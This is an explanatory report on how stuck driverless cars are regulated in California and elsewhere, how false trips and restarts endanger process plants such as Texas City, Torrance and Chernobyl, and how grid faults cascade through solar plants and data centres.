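The department needs to know how often cars get stuck to use these measures sensibly. Companies must now report each immobilization, including the speed limit, the length of the stop, how they tried to move the car, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped together.

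These reports will miss many of the stops that bothered San Francisco. The regulations define an immobilization as a stop in an active lane where the car cannot drive on and someone must retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. If a car waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives off by itself, nobody has had to do either. The State Assembly's paper gives the blackout as an example of immobilization, but nearly all of Waymo's long stops that day ended with the car driving on, so they apparently don't meet the definition.

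### How SB 1246 changed

AB 1777 required driverless car companies to answer the phone but not to send anyone. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this could leave local emergency crews to deal with the car. SB 1246 was an attempt to make the companies deal with it instead.

The bill initially set strict time limits and staffing requirements. In a release titled *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Cortese's office promised first responders that a company representative would be on the scene within ten minutes. By May, the bill required a company to move an obstructing car within five minutes of detecting the obstruction if the car was drivable, and within 30 minutes if it needed a tow truck or staff. It also required one remote worker for every five robotaxis, and required all remote staff to be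 in the United States and hold a Californian driving licence.

Firefighters' and highway patrol officers' associations supported the bill. Cortese argued that emergency crews could not wait for understaffed companies to respond. The sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, cited the blackout as proof that existing rules were inadequate for so many cars. The union also argued that because driverless cars replace human drivers in the United States, the jobs they create should be there too. That argument is about employment, and it gives little reason to think that basing the jobs in the United States would get cars moving sooner, since the extra signal delay from abroad is tiny.

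The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association replied that the bill would conflict with obligations about to take effect, and asked the legislature to see how those worked first. This was a reasonable request in June 2026, because the 30-second rule was still at least a week from taking effect. The association also pointed to the training companies already gave police and firefighters. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria" and preferred rules about performance. By that standard, the limits on how long a car could block a road were better than the staffing ratio, because a company could meet them however it liked.

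Staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation opposed both the one-to-five ratio and the time limits. They pointed out that the study behind the ratio also found that people could manage more cars, and that a fixed ratio would become outdated as the cars improved. They argued that traffic was too unpredictable for the time limits, noting that the average Los Angeles driver lost 87 hours a year to congestion, and they thought it unrealistic to fine a company $1,000 because no technician had arrived within five minutes. The traffic argument works better against the 30-minute limit, because the five-minute limit applied only to drivable cars, which would not normally need a technician.

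A better reason to be wary of the five-minute limit was that the threat of a fine would give companies a reason to make their cars move off before they were sure the way was clear. A drivable car may be standing still because it is boxed in, or because it cannot detect whether someone is underneath it. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 because it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The bill allowed exceptions, but engineers would have had to design for the ordinary case.

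The committee recommended removing the staffing ratio, both time limits and the smaller fines. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance raised two more problems on 1 July. The bill would have made companies notify emergency officials of any failure that might affect several cars, and the committee's staff worried that notices about minor incidents would overwhelm those officials. The bill would also have required outside contractors to employ at least 50 technicians. Staff said this minimum seemed arbitrary because a small towing firm might be closer to the car.

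The legislature changed both provisions. The Assembly passed the bill by 65 votes to 11 on 30 August, the Senate agreed the next day by 28 to 7, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will then have to send a technician immediately when they learn that a car is immobilized or blocking traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to drive or tow the car away. If a shared fault stops a "substantial number" of a company's cars in one place, the company must immediately tell local officials where those cars are.

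There is no fixed arrival time, but the DMV will publish guidelines on reasonable response times by the date the law takes effect, allowing for factors such as the type of road and the size of the fleet. Companies will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and enough staff to respond immediately. Each company estimates that number itself, so one that plans for ordinary demand could still have a queue in a blackout. The duty to respond immediately also does not apply when a wider mobile network failure outside the company's control cuts off its cars.

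Only remote drivers will have to be in the United States. Waymo's staff advise the cars without steering them, so they count as remote assistants, and the company can keep employing them abroad. In the findings at the start of the law, the legislature states that people who provide "remote input" must also be in the country, but the binding section does not require this.

A city attorney or county counsel can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician as required. A larger penalty, up to $10,000 per car, applies if a commercial car obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. The Cruise car that delayed firefighters for 17 minutes in July 2023 would not have incurred this penalty. It is unclear when the 30 minutes would start if a dispatcher is stuck on hold and has not yet been able to ask for a technician.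 The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and may consider causes outside the company's control.

A lawsuit over a single stalled car might cost the city more than it recovered, but one over a mass stall could recover more because the penalty applies to each car. The new law's reporting requirements may also help. Companies must report their technicians' response times and how they handle obstructions, a broader category than immobilizations, and the DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each company.

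### Federal, Texan and German approaches

In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers to fix the problem themselves. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* quoted a letter from the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, describing a "clear pattern" of interference over several months. Driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison noted that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail.

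NHTSA planned to meet the developers by the end of that month to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with serious problems. The letter set no technical requirement, but NHTSA was right to focus on how the cars themselves behave, because most of the faults it listed happen before anyone has time to phone. A car that recognises a fire scene and turns away doesn't need a geofence, so it also helps crews who have never arranged to send one.

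The agency has also begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars. These could eventually displace some of California's rules, because the state's vehicle code gives way to NHTSA's regulations where the two conflict.

Texas relies mainly on its power to decide which companies may operate driverless vehicles. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles since the end of May 2026. They must also give the Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how first responders should deal with the vehicles. The motor vehicle department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. This gives the state strong leverage over companies, but a police officer facing a blocked street has little more than the instructions in the plan.

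Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. When the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take steps to keep traffic safe. Under AB 1777, by contrast, the company's specific duties mostly begin when an official calls. The German rule works well when a car is stranded on a fast road at night and the passengers need help before any official knows about it. But if many cars stopped at once, companies following the rule would face the same staff shortage that Waymo did.

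### Mistakes and misuse

A company that must pass a geofence order on to its cars within two minutes has little time to check who sent it. AB 1777 allows officials to use any common means of communication, and its list of officials is open-ended. The company and the police can agree on passwords or a verified telephone number during the six-week preparation period, but the law does not require them to. A forged geofence would mostly inconvenience passengers. Someone who persuaded hotline staff to immobilize cars could do more damage, because the cars would be stopped in traffic.

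Real officials could misuse their powers too. AB 1777 limits geofences and the use of the override to emergencies, but it sets no such limit on asking a remote operator to immobilize a car. An officer could make that request to hold a passenger who has done nothing wrong. From 2028, companies must keep records of how they respond to officials' requests, which would at least make it possible to investigate a complaint.

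Honest mistakes are probably a greater risk. During a wildfire, an officer who draws the area too large may take away the only transport of someone who needs to get out. An officer who orders 20 cars out of a narrow district may fill the street that the fire engines are using. Sometimes the cars should stay where they are, but an official can't order that with a geofence and has to phone the company instead. The company can see where all its cars are and the official can see the hoses and smoke, so a short conversation may produce a better plan than an order from either.

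Most officers will rarely get the practice they need to handle driverless cars. Six companies hold permits to test without a driver in California, and their vehicles differ. SB 1246 directs the state's police standards commission to approve the companies' training on overrides and to create a voluntary course for officers. An untrained officer who puts a stopped car in neutral on a San Francisco hill could send it rolling downhill.

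Finally, companies may come to depend on police and firefighters to move their cars. Theresa Rutherford, president of the union SEIU 1021, argued in a release from Senator Dave Cortese's office that companies should not shift the costs of malfunctioning technology onto local governments and their workers. Each improvement to the override makes it easier for a firefighter to move a car, which makes it less urgent for the company to send someone. The duty to dispatch a technician is meant to prevent this, but a crew on its way to a fire will not wait for one. If firefighters always cleared the cars within ten minutes, the company would never owe the $10,000 penalty, however often its cars blocked them. It would still have to send a technician each time or risk the smaller penalty.

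## False trips and restarts in process plants

Traffic can flow again once somebody moves a stalled robotaxi, but an oil refinery or chemical plant is much harder to stop and restart. A shut-down unit may still hold tonnes of hot, flammable liquid, and workers have to restart it largely by hand.

### What happens when a unit trips

A safety instrumented system shuts down all or part of a unit when a reading reaches a dangerous level. It works independently of the unit's routine controls and consists of sensors, a logic solver (a simple, reliable computer) and usually valves. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline running from equipment built for 139 bar to equipment built for 48 bar. Three sensors measure the pressure. If any two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two valves in the pipe, either of which can stop the flow alone.

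The valves close quickly, but the rest of the unit may take hours to settle. A 50-metre steel pipe that cools by 300°C shrinks by about 18 centimetres and pulls on its joints, which may leak. Gas that was flowing to the next vessel has nowhere to go, so relief valves release it to a flare, which burns it at the top of a tall stack. Much of the liquid stays where it was when the valves closed.

Liquid left in an idle unit can become dangerous. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes two such cases in a digest on startups and shutdowns. In 2002, a distillation column in Mississippi exploded five weeks after workers had shut it down with 1,200 gallons of a chemical still inside. They thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaking through valves had kept heating the chemical until it decomposed. At a plastics plant in Georgia in 2001, mechanical trouble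 during a startup sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic to a holding tank, where it kept producing gas and plugged the tank's vent. Twelve hours after the attempted startup, workers were opening the tank when the cover blew off, killing three of them.

Restarting is difficult partly because operators rarely do it. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, notes that many plants need manual operation during startup. Valves may be in the wrong position, and operators may be tired from long shifts and under pressure to resume production.

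Operators may have to switch off some of the protection to restart a plant. If a trip shuts down a pump whenever the flow is too low, nobody can start the pump, because the flow is zero until the pump runs. Operators therefore override the trip for a few minutes and must remember to restore it. AIChE's *Be Smart Safe Restart* (2020) lists bypassed or disabled alarms among the things to check before restarting equipment.

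### How many accidents happen during startup?

The best-known figures come from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored affiliate of AIChE. According to the CSB's digest, the CCPS found that most process safety incidents happen during startup, when they are five times more frequent than during normal operation. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) calls startup "a particularly vulnerable time".

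The two CCPS claims are hard to reconcile. If "five times more often" means per hour, startups could account for most incidents only if plants spent more than a sixth of their time starting up. The CCPS says startup is only a small portion of a plant's life. If that portion is 2%, a fivefold hourly risk would mean about 9% of incidents happen during startup. For half of all incidents to happen then, the hourly risk during startup would have to be about 49 times the risk at other times.

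The evidence behind the claims is also old. The CCPS published them in 1995, citing a 1992 list of large property losses compiled by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. A list of the most expensive accidents gives little information about smaller ones. The CSB's digest also cites a 2010 trade article for the claim that half of the refining industry's incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* describes the source as a study led by ExxonMobil. That claim covers much more than startups, so it doesn't confirm the CCPS figure.

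AIChE's bulletin gives a much lower share. Of 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, three, or 8%, happened during the startup of continuous process equipment, though those three killed 22 people. The CSB chooses which accidents to investigate, and some of the 38 may have happened at sites with no continuous equipment, so the 8% figure is only a rough check.

The oil company Amoco had better data, because it could compare incidents with its own operating records. In 1996 it analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups. The figures all show that startup is more dangerous than normal running, but they differ on how much more.

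None of these figures separates restarts after a false trip from other startups. After planned maintenance, the unit is cold and workers have opened much of its equipment, so they may have left valves in the wrong position. After a false trip, fewer things have changed, but the unit is still full and nobody has planned the restart. It isn't clear which kind of startup is more dangerous, so the figures cannot show how many people false trips injure.

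### Voting

Requiring two of three detectors to agree before a plant shuts down is an example of voting. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the usual arrangements as one sensor, one-of-two, two-of-two and two-of-three. In names like two-of-three, the first number is how many sensors must signal danger before the unit trips. Kenexis advises choosing among them based on how the equipment fails, how much safety the plant needs, and how often false trips would happen and what they would cost.

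Each arrangement has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not respond to a real danger, and a spurious trip rate, which is the number of false trips a year. Suppose a sensor falsely signals danger 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and loses its ability to signal danger 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. Technicians test it every year and take 24 hours to repair any fault they know about.

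A failed sensor can look just like a working one while the plant runs normally, so nobody notices until the yearly test. By then, it has been broken for half a year on average. With 0.02 failures per year, the chance that a given sensor is broken when danger arises is therefore 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01.

A one-of-two arrangement misses a danger only if both sensors are dead. The probability of this is about 0.00013, a third higher than 0.01 times 0.01, because both sensors are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the test. The arrangement also doubles false trips to 0.2 a year.

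With two-of-three voting, a false trip requires two false signals at once. The three sensors together produce 0.3 false signals a year. During the 24 hours it takes to repair one sensor, the chance of a false signal from either of the other two is 0.2 ÷ 365. Multiplying these gives about 0.00016 false trips a year, or about one every 6,000 years.

The table uses Ye's formulas, where D is the yearly rate of undetected dangerous failures per sensor, S is the yearly rate of false signals, T is the time between tests and R is the repair time. T and R are in years. The last two columns assume that 5% of failures have a cause that affects all the sensors at once.

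| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year | Failure on demand with shared causes | False trips a year with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | DT/2 = 0.01 | S = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One-of-two | (DT)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2S = 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.2 |
| Two-of-two | DT = 0.02 | 2S²R = 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Two-of-three | (DT)² = 0.0004 | 6S²R = 0.00016 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |

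Shared causes account for nearly all the false trips in the two-of-three arrangement. Frost might affect all three sensors, or one technician might calibrate them all wrongly. If 5% of false signals have a shared cause, they produce 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, false trips a year, about 30 times as many as independent faults do. The remedy, as with the nuclear industry's emergency generators, is to use different kinds of sensor or have different people calibrate them.

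The low rate of false trips from independent faults also depends on somebody noticing the first false signal. PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, uses a formula that in effect assumes a faulty sensor stays in place until the next test. With the same sensors and yearly tests, the formula gives a two-of-three system about 0.024 false trips a year, roughly 150 times the rate with prompt repair. An alarm that sounds when one sensor disagrees with the other two can therefore prevent more false trips than reducing shared causes.

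Better sensors may not reduce false trips much if the valves are causing them. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software manual, says extra sensors are relatively cheap, but valve arrangements that tolerate both kinds of failure are expensive. In Ye's pipeline, the flow stops if either valve closes by mistake. If each did so 0.1 times a year, the pair would cause 0.2 false trips a year however good the sensors were.

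False trips add up because a large unit may have dozens of safety functions. Fifty functions with one-of-two sensors would produce ten false trips a year. With two-of-three sensors, the same fifty would produce about one every four years, including trips from failures with a shared cause.

### Texas City: overfilling a tower to avoid a trip

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. It happened during a startup after a month of maintenance, not after a false trip, but CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows that the operators' usual way of avoiding a trip contributed to the explosion.

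The operators were filling a 52-metre tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Liquid from the bottom of the tower flowed through a furnace. If the flow fell too low, a trip shut down the furnace to keep its tubes from overheating, and this also halted the startup. The level in the tower often swung during startups, so operators kept it higher than the written procedure allowed. Over 19 startups, including the last, the level set off the high alarm 65 times and the low alarm only nine. In 15 of those startups, it rose above the range of the gauge, so nobody could tell how much liquid was in the tower.

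On the day of the explosion, operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, and its reading fell as the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 2.4 metres when the real level was 48 metres. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, and a second one never sounded. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time.

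Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and the pressure opened the relief valves. The valves led to an old vent stack without a flare, and flammable liquid shot out of the top of the stack. The vapour exploded at about 1:20 p.m. All the dead were in or near contractors' trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

The tower had no trip for too much liquid, although the furnace had one for too little flow. The CSB recommends automatic shutdown for towers like this. Even with the faulty gauge, a trip set at 90% of the gauge's range would have activated, because the gauge read 97% when the operators began circulating liquid that morning. But it would also have interrupted most of the earlier startups, so the operators would have had a strong incentive to bypass it unless BP had first dealt with the swings in level.

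### Torrance: a standby state that was not safe

In February 2015, a fluid catalytic cracker at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, tripped for a good reason and exploded almost two days later. The unit uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. The catalyst circulates between a reactor containing hydrocarbons and a regenerator containing air, and valves keep the hydrocarbons and air from mixing.

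At 12:50 p.m. on 16 February, the expander, a machine on the air side, was vibrating so badly that the control system put the unit into a standby state called "Safe Park". The valves closed, the oil feed and main air blower stopped, and steam flowed into the reactor. According to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), hydrocarbons remained in a large distillation column next to the reactor. An electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust from exhaust gas with charged plates that give off sparks, stayed on.

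Two barriers kept the hydrocarbons away from those sparks. One was a layer of catalyst on top of a closed valve between the reactor and the regenerator. But six years of operation had eroded the valve, and the catalyst leaked through within minutes. The other was the steam, which was meant to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column.

After operators tried four times to restart the expander, managers decided to open it for inspection. They reused a 2012 plan, called the "Variance", that allowed workers to depart from the normal safety rules. On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping where workers needed to fit a metal plate, which showed that the spent slide valve was leaking. A manager wrote in notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?"

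The work continued, and operators cut the main steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500 so that the workers could get closer. That was well above the plan's minimum of 2,000, but nobody had calculated whether the minimum was enough. An operator had questioned the figure, and a supervisor had replied that engineers had looked at it. The pressure in the column was also about twice as high as in 2012 because a heat exchanger was leaking light hydrocarbons into it. Hydrocarbons now flowed back through the reactor and the leaking valve towards the precipitator. Gas alarms went off and the crew increased the steam, but too late to prevent the precipitator from exploding at 8:48 a.m.

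The refinery did not directly check whether either barrier worked. It monitored the valve's position rather than the amount of catalyst on top of it, and the steam flow rather than the difference in pressure. Its gas detectors upstream of the precipitator could detect only carbon monoxide. Engineers had assumed that escaping hydrocarbons would partly burn in the regenerator and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for this. The detectors therefore missed a leak that they might have caught during normal operation.

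ExxonMobil kept the unit in Safe Park partly because restarting from there was faster and partly because it believed a full shutdown could be more dangerous. Given the evidence on startups and shutdowns, that belief was reasonable while both barriers worked. After one failed, the company needed to compare the danger of a full shutdown with that of relying on steam alone, but it never did. It also had no procedure specifying when operators must leave Safe Park and shut the unit down.

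Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while running from the blast. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid but did not break them open. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

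CSB's *Status Change Summary* on one recommendation reports that the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure for Safe Park and changed the precipitator's controls so that it switches off when the main air blower stops. Switching off the power helps, though the CSB found industry references suggesting that a precipitator may contain ignition sources for hours afterwards. CSB's *Status Change Summary* on another recommendation reports that the owner also finished installing restraints in 2021 to hold back debris if the precipitator explodes again.

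### Chernobyl: a shutdown that first added power

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown itself was dangerous. On 26 April 1986, operators were testing a turbine at the plant's fourth reactor during a planned shutdown. At 1:23:40 a.m. one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent all the control rods into the core.

Control rods normally slow a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod moved back in, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part had gone in far enough to compensate. For the first few seconds, inserting the rods could therefore speed up the reaction near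 the bottom. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a "scram", and this the "positive scram" effect.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that the size of the effect depended on how power was distributed through the core and how the reactor was operating. Pressing the button was much less dangerous if many rods were already partly inserted. That night most of them were almost fully withdrawn, so many rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core at once.

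Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The operating log records severe shocks and the rods stopping before they reached the bottom. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, but the reactor was destroyed within about seven.

Experts disagree about whether the shutdown started the runaway. Some think the test had already started it by slowing the pumps that sent cooling water through the core, so that more of the water boiled. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so boiling sped up the reaction in an RBMK. The IAEA's report held that the slowing pumps were at least part of the cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic controls had compensated for this and that power had not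 risen while the pumps slowed. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident, so he had an interest in blaming the reactor's design. But the order of events fits his account, since the first power alarms came after the shutdown button was pressed.

The plant's rules made the problem worse. Operators had to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. The authorities had added this rule after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, and staff at Chernobyl understood it as a way to keep power evenly distributed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They did not know that withdrawing too many rods could also make the shutdown itself dangerous. An operator who found too few rods left and obeyed the rule by pressing the button would have used the shutdown system just when it was most likely to increase the power. It would have been safer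 to reinsert some rods gradually first, but only an operator who knew about the effect would have seen why.

### Why operators bypass protection

If a safety system often trips for no reason, operators stop trusting it. Ye warns that they may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently. While it is bypassed, it cannot respond to real danger.

Even short bypasses can cancel the benefit of extra sensors. In the earlier example, a one-of-two arrangement had a probability of failure on demand of 0.00013, before counting shared causes of failure. If operators bypass it for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, its average probability of failure rises to just over 0.01. The two sensors then give no more protection than one sensor that is never bypassed.

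On paper, one-of-two is about a third as likely to fail as two-of-three, which has a probability of failure of 0.0004. But less than two and a half hours of bypass a year is enough to cancel this advantage. Since one-of-two also trips falsely much more often, two-of-three may well be safer in practice. The calculation assumes that danger is equally likely at any time. If operators bypass the system mostly during startups, when accidents are more likely, even less bypass time would cancel the advantage.

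During a bypass, the plant usually relies on someone to watch the reading and act in time. The CCPS ranks procedures that depend on people as the least reliable kind of safeguard, below automatic shutdown systems, according to the CSB's report on Texas City. The level reading that an operator was watching at Texas City was wrong by more than 45 metres.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the standard also requires an estimate of the rate but does not explain how to make one. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability in the oil and gas industry, goes further and calls for an analysis to confirm that a design balances safety and production.

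Ye finds that engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on the probability of failure on demand. Ye also points out that a technical report from ISA, the American automation society, gives an incorrect formula for two-of-four voting. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, warn against using the same term for a false signal from a single component, a false trip of a safety function and a false shutdown of the whole process. Counting every false signal as a trip would make a two-of-three sensor arrangement appear to cause three times as many false trips as a single sensor, when it causes far fewer.

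The standard lets each plant choose its maximum rate of false trips. A company that considers only lost production may accept frequent false trips on a cheap unit, although its operators face the same restart hazards and have the same reason to bypass the system. The company would do better to include the restart hazards and the risk of bypassing in its calculation.

The CSB warns in its digest that critical safety devices "must not be bypassed" during troubleshooting at startup or shutdown. This does not necessarily rule out a planned override of a low-flow trip while a pump starts. But the override should end automatically once the flow is established, or after a few minutes if it never is, so that a busy operator does not have to remember to switch the trip back on.

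## Power plants and loads that disconnect during grid faults

When a power station disconnects, every other station on the same grid has to help replace its output within seconds, whereas the danger from a refinery unit tripping is mostly at the refinery.

### Why supply and demand must match

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations must generate electricity as fast as customers use it. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, shows whether they are doing so. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with this frequency. If one station disconnects, the others at first supply the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If a large customer disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

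The frequency initially falls at f0·ΔP/(2HS), where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, and S is the total rated power of the generators running on the grid. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply that rated power from their rotational energy alone. The 2 appears because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

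Suppose a 100-gigawatt (GW) grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 1.2 GW. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1.2 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100), or 0.09 Hz a second. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would reach 59.5 Hz in about 5.5 seconds, and many North American utilities start cutting off customers automatically at around that level. Other stations normally increase their output before then, but on a grid a quarter of the size, they would have less than 1.5 seconds to do so.

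Low frequency can damage turbine blades, and high voltage can break down insulation. Each station therefore has protective equipment that disconnects it when either goes beyond a set limit. This is sensible for the owner, but each disconnection may push the frequency or voltage closer to the limits of the remaining stations, causing a cascade if they disconnect too.

### Blue Cut: solar plants that misread the frequency

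On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of major transmission lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. Protective equipment cleared them all normally, but four of them also made solar plants stop supplying power, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. The largest loss was 1,178 megawatts (MW) of solar output at 11:45 a.m., caused by a fault that lasted about 41 milliseconds. The fault had not cut off any of the solar plants from the grid.

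About 700 MW of the loss came from solar plants whose inverters measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. Inverters are electronic devices that turn the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid. Many of them were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 Hz. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and they misread the distortion as a low frequency, although the grid's real frequency never went below 59.867 Hz. A cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 at 57 Hz, so an inverter that timed single cycles could make this mistake with a timing error of less than a millisecond.

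Low voltage caused the loss of another 450 MW or so. The inverters affected stayed connected but stopped feeding in current until the voltage recovered, then took about two minutes to return to full output. The grid had enough reserve to cover the loss, and its frequency was back to normal in about seven minutes.

The loss of 700 MW was a false stop with a common cause, since many inverters had the same setting and received the same distorted wave. Sensor voting, as used in process plants, would not have helped, because every sensor would have measured that wave. A short delay before disconnecting would have worked better, and the manufacturers recommended adding one. Part of the problem was that many manufacturers thought NERC's standard PRC-024 required plants to disconnect instantly at 57 Hz, when it only permitted them to.

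Utility and grid staff found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including those on the day of the fire. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists later losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW in the spring of 2024, all after faults that protective equipment had cleared correctly.

### Virginia: data centres that left together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector called a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Virginia. Many faults on power lines clear by themselves, so circuit breakers automatically try reconnecting the line. This fault was permanent, and three attempts from each end of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

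Data centres nearby switched about 1,500 MW of load to backup power. Batteries normally power the servers during a voltage dip, and many data centres then return to the grid automatically. But some count the dips and typically switch to backup after three within a minute. They then stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

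The frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 Hz. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors, which raise voltage, to bring it back down. NERC found no serious effect on the grid.

Counting dips is reasonable for a single building, because several in a row may mean that worse is coming and the batteries do not last long. But the power line's reconnection sequence would always produce several dips if a fault was permanent. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, blames two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. In a personal commentary, POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia adds that companies copied designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together.

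PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand across PJM's grid fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. That is less than the 4,069 MW that disconnected, perhaps because some data centres had already reconnected. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

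The second wave of disconnections is the more worrying part of the July 2026 event. Grid operators can plan for a large loss if they know its size, but here one group of data centres disconnected to protect itself and caused another group to disconnect. Power plants in Spain had set each other off in the same way a year earlier, with far worse results.

### Iberia: a cascade in 90 seconds

High voltage started the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it to bring the voltage down. If a generator disconnects while absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises.

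ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, traces the blackout to several interacting weaknesses. In the half hour before it, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report, large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW, starting at 12:32 p.m. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as the voltage was rising.

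| Time | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar | Voltage rose further |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar tripped near Badajoz | Voltage rose further |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar tripped in five provinces | Frequency fell, and by 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing step with the rest of Europe |
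| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnected; the link to Morocco had already gone | Only a direct-current link to France remained |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnected | The grid collapsed |

More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain. The blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the electricity the two countries were using.

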